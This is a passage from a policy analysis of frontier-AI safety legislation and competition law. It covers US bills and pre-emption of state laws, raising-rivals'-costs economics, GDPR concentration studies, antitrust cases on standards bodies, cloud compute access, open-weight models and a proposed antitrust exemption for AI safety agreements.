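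| AEGIS Act, drafted by Anthropic | In Anthropic's June framework, developers of very large models that earn over $500m a year from AI or spend over $1bn on AI research | Testing, safety plans, public reports, outside evaluation, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Private draft, not introduced |

California's law came first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. The law therefore shares the EU code's main weakness, which is that each company sets its own limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic preferred a federal rule but backed the bill in 2025 because it did not want to wait for Washington.

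Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as having a tiered system of oversight. The bill would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Lau and colleagues write that Trahan may go ahead with her new version without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in January, it will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

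Anthropic began showing a draft bill to members of Congress in the autumn. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only if it threatened to cause more than $1bn of damage, or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

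Critics found this too weak, and thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects several of their reactions. Nathan Calvin argues that the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law, partly because it would take away state courts' power to stop a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He also objects that the government would not license the evaluators, who could then compete to offer the easiest audit. In the draft's favour, Bullock argues that a president could abuse a broad power to shut down models. Anthropic has reason to worry about such abuse, because the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI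 safety Bill to US lawmakers* recounts.

A legal duty has two advantages over every reward in the earlier sections. It reaches developers that would decline the reward, and it does not require the government to give up electricity or tax revenue or to limit victims' claims. But these five measures mostly require disclosure and checking, which cost developers little compared with a delayed release. None sets a common waiting period before release, where a rule binding all developers would save each of them the most. The two federal proposals could stop a particular model, but only after the government had found it dangerous.

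### Pre-emption as a reward

Congress can also offer pre-emption of state law to developers that accept a national standard, because the US Constitution allows a valid federal law to override state law. The federal law can be a ceiling, which prevents states from requiring more, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in force.

The three state laws cost a hypothetical developer $15m a year, and it expects future state laws to cost another $10m. It would accept a federal standard costing up to $25m a year if that standard were a ceiling, which would stop states from imposing stricter rules. If the standard were a floor, and stricter state rules still cost the developer $6m a year, it would accept a federal standard costing up to $19m.

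The successive bills suggest a negotiation over how far federal law should block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In June 2026 a House draft, the Great American AI Act, combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with twice-yearly audits of the leading developers (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. The FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia traces to that draft in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), would block new state duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules in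 those areas a minimum that states could exceed.

Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same three areas. In June the company had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft is consistent with this only if its federal duties count as strong, and the critics' main complaint is that they don't.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, claims that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600bn by 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that $561bn of this is extra tax revenue, which CCIA expects because it assumes companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate therefore gives little indication of how much developers would save on compliance.

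Federal pre-emption of state laws also benefits all developers equally, including those that fought the federal standard. It can therefore win the industry's consent to a compulsory law, but it gives individual companies no reason to join a voluntary standard. Congress could give them one by exempting developers from state laws only if they join a federal scheme. Banks already have a similar choice, since a national charter exempts them from some state rules.

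The bargain also fails if developers can get the reward without giving anything in return. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's view that a president has no power to abolish state laws. The White House has had more success by persuasion. In February 2026 it told a leader of Utah's Senate that a frontier AI bill there was "unfixable", and the bill died, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Each state bill that fails this way reduces what developers would concede to get a national rule.

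The November elections had the opposite effect. Democrats took full control of six more states, according to Lau and colleagues, and many of the winning candidates had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance. If the invented developer now expects future state laws to cost it $20m a year instead of $10m, it would accept a federal standard costing up to $35m in return for a ceiling. Even for a floor it would accept up to $29m, more than Congress could previously have asked in return for a ceiling. The $29m figure holds only if the new state laws are mostly weaker than the federal standard, because stricter laws would survive under a floor and leave the developer little reason to support one.

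## How a standard can shut out competitors

A developer may also favour a compulsory standard because it would burden rivals more than itself. Economists call it market foreclosure when competitors lose access to customers or to an input they need for reasons other than a worse product. A safety standard can cause this if small firms cannot afford compliance, if established firms write tests that suit their own methods, or if a company that controls an input such as compute refuses to supply firms without a certificate.

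A voluntary standard can also shut firms out if the benefits of joining are large enough. A small developer can ignore a label that few customers ask for, but not one that every bank, insurer and cloud company demands. The benefits that persuade most developers to join therefore put a firm that cannot qualify at the greatest disadvantage.

### Compliance bills that small firms cannot afford

A $20m compliance cost is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer with sales of $10bn and 40 per cent for one with sales of $50m. The large developer could even profit from the standard. If the small firm closed, all its customers moved to the large one, and half of each extra dollar of sales was profit, the large developer would gain $25m a year, more than it spends on compliance. In practice the customers would spread across several suppliers, so the large developer would recover its cost only if several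 small rivals closed.

A fixed cost like this helps the large developer only if it drives rivals out or stops new ones from starting. A small firm that stays in business has no reason to raise its prices, because it owes the $20m however much it sells. Costs that grow with sales do give it a reason, and Hviid and Olczak write in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on those.

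### How a company can gain from a rule that costs it money

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a dominant firm that sets the market price and many small rivals that follow it. If a rule raises the rivals' costs, they produce less, and the dominant firm can sell the same quantity as before at a higher price. It profits from the rule if this price rise is larger than the rise in its own average cost. It does not have to bankrupt its rivals or sell at a loss in the hope of recovering the money later.

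Their equations imply that, for a small change,

price rise = rise in rivals' costs × (1 − *m*)*s* ÷ [(1 − *m*)*s* + *d*].

Here *m* is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1 per cent, rivals expand by *s* per cent and customers cut their purchases by *d* per cent. The rivals' costs are their costs of serving one more customer.

Suppose a leading developer has 60 per cent of the market, *s* is 2 and *d* is 0.5. A rule requiring human review of risky requests adds $1 a month to rivals' cost of serving each customer, which lets the leader charge about 62 cents more. If the review costs the leader only 40 cents per customer, because it has automated most of the work, it gains 22 cents per customer. If *d* is 2 instead, because customers can easily do without the product or buy one the rule does not cover, the price rises by only 29 cents and the leader loses 11 cents per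 customer.

A rule can hurt rivals without harming the public. Salop and Scheffman accept that customers may be better off even at a higher price if the rule makes the product worth more to them. Liebeler, a critic of the theory, stresses that courts require evidence of harm to competition, not just to a competitor. A standard that forces a careless developer to spend more on testing harms that developer, but the extra testing may be the standard's purpose.

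### Market concentration after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European privacy law that took effect in May 2018, shows how a costly rule that covers large and small firms alike can shift business to the large ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after that date. Within a week, websites' use of vendors for European visitors fell by 15 per cent. Because websites were more likely to drop small vendors, the relative concentration of the vendor market rose by 17 per cent, with most of the increase coming from Google and Facebook's gains in share.

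Across all vendors, both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. They lasted longer in advertising, which regulators scrutinised most. This could mean websites went back to small vendors where they did not expect enforcement.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, which follows more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law to six months after it. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its share of advertising and analytics grew. Six months is too short to show whether the change was permanent.

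The effect on new products may have been larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and estimates that the law led about a third of the apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Because apps throughout the store faced the law at once, the estimate depends heavily on timing, and other changes in the market could account for part of it.

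In the website studies, small vendors lost business because their customers dropped them, whether or not the vendors could afford to comply. A bank that fears blame for an unsafe AI agent could similarly buy only from the biggest developers. Exempting small developers from a standard would not solve this and might make it worse, because an exempt developer would have no certificate to show the bank.

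### Who writes the tests

aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a "company that helps set the safety threshold" for a type of capability also influences whether and when a rival's model passes. The companies with the most expertise in testing frontier models are the ones that build them. Just Security lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which they already collaborate. If those six wrote a common standard, they could in good faith choose the methods they know best and still disadvantage a developer that works differently.

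The US Supreme Court has ruled in several cases where companies used, or allegedly used, private standards bodies against competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electric cables, wanted the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic in its electrical code. Many state and local governments adopt this code as law. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390.

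The steel companies had not broken the association's rules, but the Court held that Allied could still be liable for the harm the vote did in the market. American law protects companies that lobby a government, even for selfish reasons, but the Court refused to extend that protection to lobbying within a private association whose voters had a financial interest in the result. An AI developer can therefore ask California for a law that would hurt its rivals, but it risks paying damages if it packs a private standards committee to get the same rule.

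Officials can also exclude a competitor through the way they interpret a standard. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety code for boilers that the society published. Volunteers from industry answered questions about the code. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, but Hydrolevel won one of the company's customers with a device that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the relevant subcommittee. He and the subcommittee's chairman then helped draft a question to the society about such delays, and the chairman wrote the reply. The reply implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying the device.

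The Court held the society liable because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. An AI standards body that borrows engineers from developers would face the same risk. It should keep those engineers away from rulings on a rival's product and let the rival appeal.

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) involved both an allegedly biased test and the loss of an input. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas companies and makers of competing burners, tested gas appliances and gave a seal to those that passed. Radiant Burners alleged that the association had twice refused its burner on arbitrary grounds, and that gas companies would not supply gas for a burner without the seal. Lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it, holding that such a joint refusal to supply gas would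 break antitrust law if proven.

### Cloud companies that compete with their customers

Compute could play the part that gas played in that case. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cloud companies could help enforce AI rules by cutting off developers without a licence or refusing to run a model that breaks the rules. This would be a powerful way to enforce a standard, but many cloud companies build frontier models or have close partnerships with developers that do. The paper mentions Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's links with Amazon and Google.

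Suppose an uncertified developer wants to rent $300m of compute from a cloud company that also sells its own AI model. At a 30 per cent margin, the cloud company would earn $90m from the rental. If refusing would move $200m of the developer's future sales to the cloud company's model, at a 50 per cent margin, the company would earn $100m instead. Refusing would then be more profitable, and the company could cite the missing certificate as a respectable reason for it.

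Companies have allegedly used control of an input to shut out competitors before. *Exclusion and Antitrust* recounts the claim that in 1914 the aluminium producer Alcoa signed contracts requiring electric utilities to withhold power from its rivals. Alcoa did not buy any of the power itself.

Heim and colleagues expect their proposal to have only a limited effect on competition, because it covers only customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That would spare small firms, but developers that spend this much are the ones most likely to threaten a cloud company's own model. The cloud company would have less freedom to invent a reason for refusing a rival if a government decided who qualifies.

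### Open-weight models

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, so anyone can download, change and run the model. The developer cannot see how people use downloaded copies, add filters to them later or take them back. A standard that requires developers to monitor customers, report misuse or withdraw a dangerous model therefore favors companies that keep their weights private.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that runs its model on its own computers can do this by ending access. An open-weight developer can shut down only the copies it hosts, so a rule that also covered downloaded copies would effectively ban releasing the weights.

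Such a ban could be justified for a model that would help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody can reverse the release. Banning the release of a much weaker model would add little safety and would protect closed developers from a competitor that gives its product away. A standards body could avoid choosing between business models by testing for results instead of prescribing methods. It could give skilled attackers a fixed budget and the access they would have in practice, including the weights if the model is open, then measure how much dangerous help they got from the model. Open models would probably fail this test more often, but a harmless one could pass, whereas a standard that required a kill switch would exclude it.

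### Two explanations for the leading developers' support

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI supports the framework proposed by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, and both proposals include outside checks on developers. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that the AI companies were "asking for barriers to entry". President Trump instead asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. But Salop and Scheffman's model shows that a leader can serve its own interests by supporting a rule that costs it money.

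The other explanation is that developers want protection from careless rivals. Askell and colleagues describe Microsoft's call for regulation of facial recognition, which included requiring companies to invest in reducing its risks. A company that pays for safeguards when its rivals don't may never recover the cost. The developer in the earlier example would lose far less from a month's delay if its rivals waited too, so it would want a common rule even if the rule drove no one out of business.

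A company can support a standard both to improve safety and to hold back competitors, and the content of the bills is better evidence of which matters more than its public statements. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold and sliding scale of duties would make it of little use against startups, but it could do more harm to a mid-sized challenger about to cross the threshold. The wider industry is also divided. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that industry groups opposed the draft that preceded the Act. A good test of a developer's motives would be whether it still supported an audit law that gave it no say over the tests or the choice of auditors.

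### What competitors may agree on

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most agreements about safety under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

Sharing technical warnings is the form of cooperation with the least antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that in 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Developers can usually also agree on common tests if the process is fair and each company decides for itself when to release its models. An agreement to release models later or improve them more slowly is much riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that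 a court could see it as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it believed low prices led to unsafe work. The Court would not accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google endorsed an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei on slowing AI development (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They will have to show that the executives made a commitment and did not merely share an opinion. The subscribers don't object to the companies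 asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Of the agreements developers might make without a government, a shared delay therefore carries the most legal risk.

A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits. The winner of a private antitrust suit normally receives three times its losses, but a standards body that has notified the government of its work pays only the actual losses. Courts must also judge its standard-setting by the rule of reason. The law covers only bodies that are open to interested parties, balance their interests and allow appeals, so a private club of leading developers would probably not qualify. It does not protect the companies that take part, so a developer that rigged a standard would still owe triple damages.

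Joint research ventures can get similar protection by notifying the government, but Just Security argues that AI safety work is often too informal for this. Companies can also ask the agencies for advice on a specific plan, but getting it often takes months. The agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors would have helped, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and began consulting on replacements only in February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity in the replacements.

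### The proposed antitrust exemption

Amodei asked in his essay for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, considers an exemption unnecessary because the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, OpenAI also says that it needs no waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google, but the talks appear to be about cooperating on safety, not a joint slowdown.

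The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, would let companies share information and help each other with serious AI risks, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI. They would first have to send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction, but would not have to wait for approval. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

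The bill contains some real safeguards. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase AI risks overall.

But the bill's ban on boycotts and on dividing up markets applies only to the exchange of information, not to agreements to limit AI. The bill also doesn't specify whose AI the companies may limit. Several cloud companies could therefore agree to refuse compute to uncertified developers, much as the gas companies allegedly refused gas, and claim the exemption. They would still have to prove their motives, but the notice would be confidential, so the excluded developer might not know what they had agreed to. Congress could close this gap by extending the ban on boycotts to agreements on delay and requiring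 that a summary of each notice be published.

### Remedies and what they cost

Each remedy for foreclosure makes the standard weaker, slower or more expensive in some way:

| Remedy | How it helps competitors | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Size thresholds | Small firms avoid the compliance bill | An exempt firm may build a dangerous model |
| Open membership | Rivals and the public can influence the tests | Decisions take longer, and companies can pack the vote |
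| Fees scaled to revenue | Small firms pay less for audits | Large firms subsidise small ones and may leave |
| Several certifiers | No single certifier can block a rival | Developers can shop for an easy one |
| Non-discriminatory compute access | Cloud companies cannot favour their own models | A provider may have to serve a customer it distrusts |
| Review dates | Unfair or outdated rules expire | Useful rules may expire too |

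Size thresholds do the most to help small firms, but they also create the greatest danger. Revenue is a poor guide to risk, because a well-funded startup with no sales can train a powerful model. A compute threshold is better, but it becomes less accurate as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it.

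A cheap first test could reduce this danger. The lowest of the four audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost the $50m developer about 1 per cent of its revenue. A standard could require this audit of every developer above a low compute threshold, and require the full $20m programme only if the model showed dangerous abilities. Some small developers still could not afford the full programme and would have to find a partner or abandon the model, which is reasonable if the model really is dangerous.

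Scaling fees to revenue helps less than it appears to. If $1m of the $20m goes to the auditor and the fee becomes 0.2 per cent of revenue, the small developer pays the auditor only $100,000. But it still spends $19m on security, staff and testing, so its total bill falls only from 40 to 38 per cent of its revenue. Somebody else also has to pay the other $900,000. Free testing tools and shared secure facilities would reduce the larger part of the bill, but the public would pay for them.

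In *Allied Tube*, the steel companies won the vote because almost anyone could join, so open membership does not always prevent abuse. A standards body can cap each industry group's share of the votes, but developers could then be outvoted by people who know less about the technology. If there are several certifiers, a body that audits them could discourage easy tests, but it would need enough staff to repeat some of their work.

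American antitrust law seldom forces a company to supply a rival, so equal access to compute would need a statute or a contract. The spare-compute condition in President Biden's order on federal land was a small step toward equal access. A stronger rule would let a cloud company refuse a developer only for published reasons, and the developer could appeal quickly to a regulator. The rule should also let the company suspend a customer immediately in an emergency, though a few companies would misuse that power before an appeal was decided.

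A review date works best if the standard stays in force until somebody replaces it. If it simply expired after three years, developers would hesitate to invest in complying during its final year, and a deadlocked committee could leave the public with no standard. Instead, the standards body could be required to publish, every three years, how many new developers had joined, how many had failed and which tests had excluded them. The largest companies would send the most lawyers to each review, but their competitors would have the figures they needed to object.
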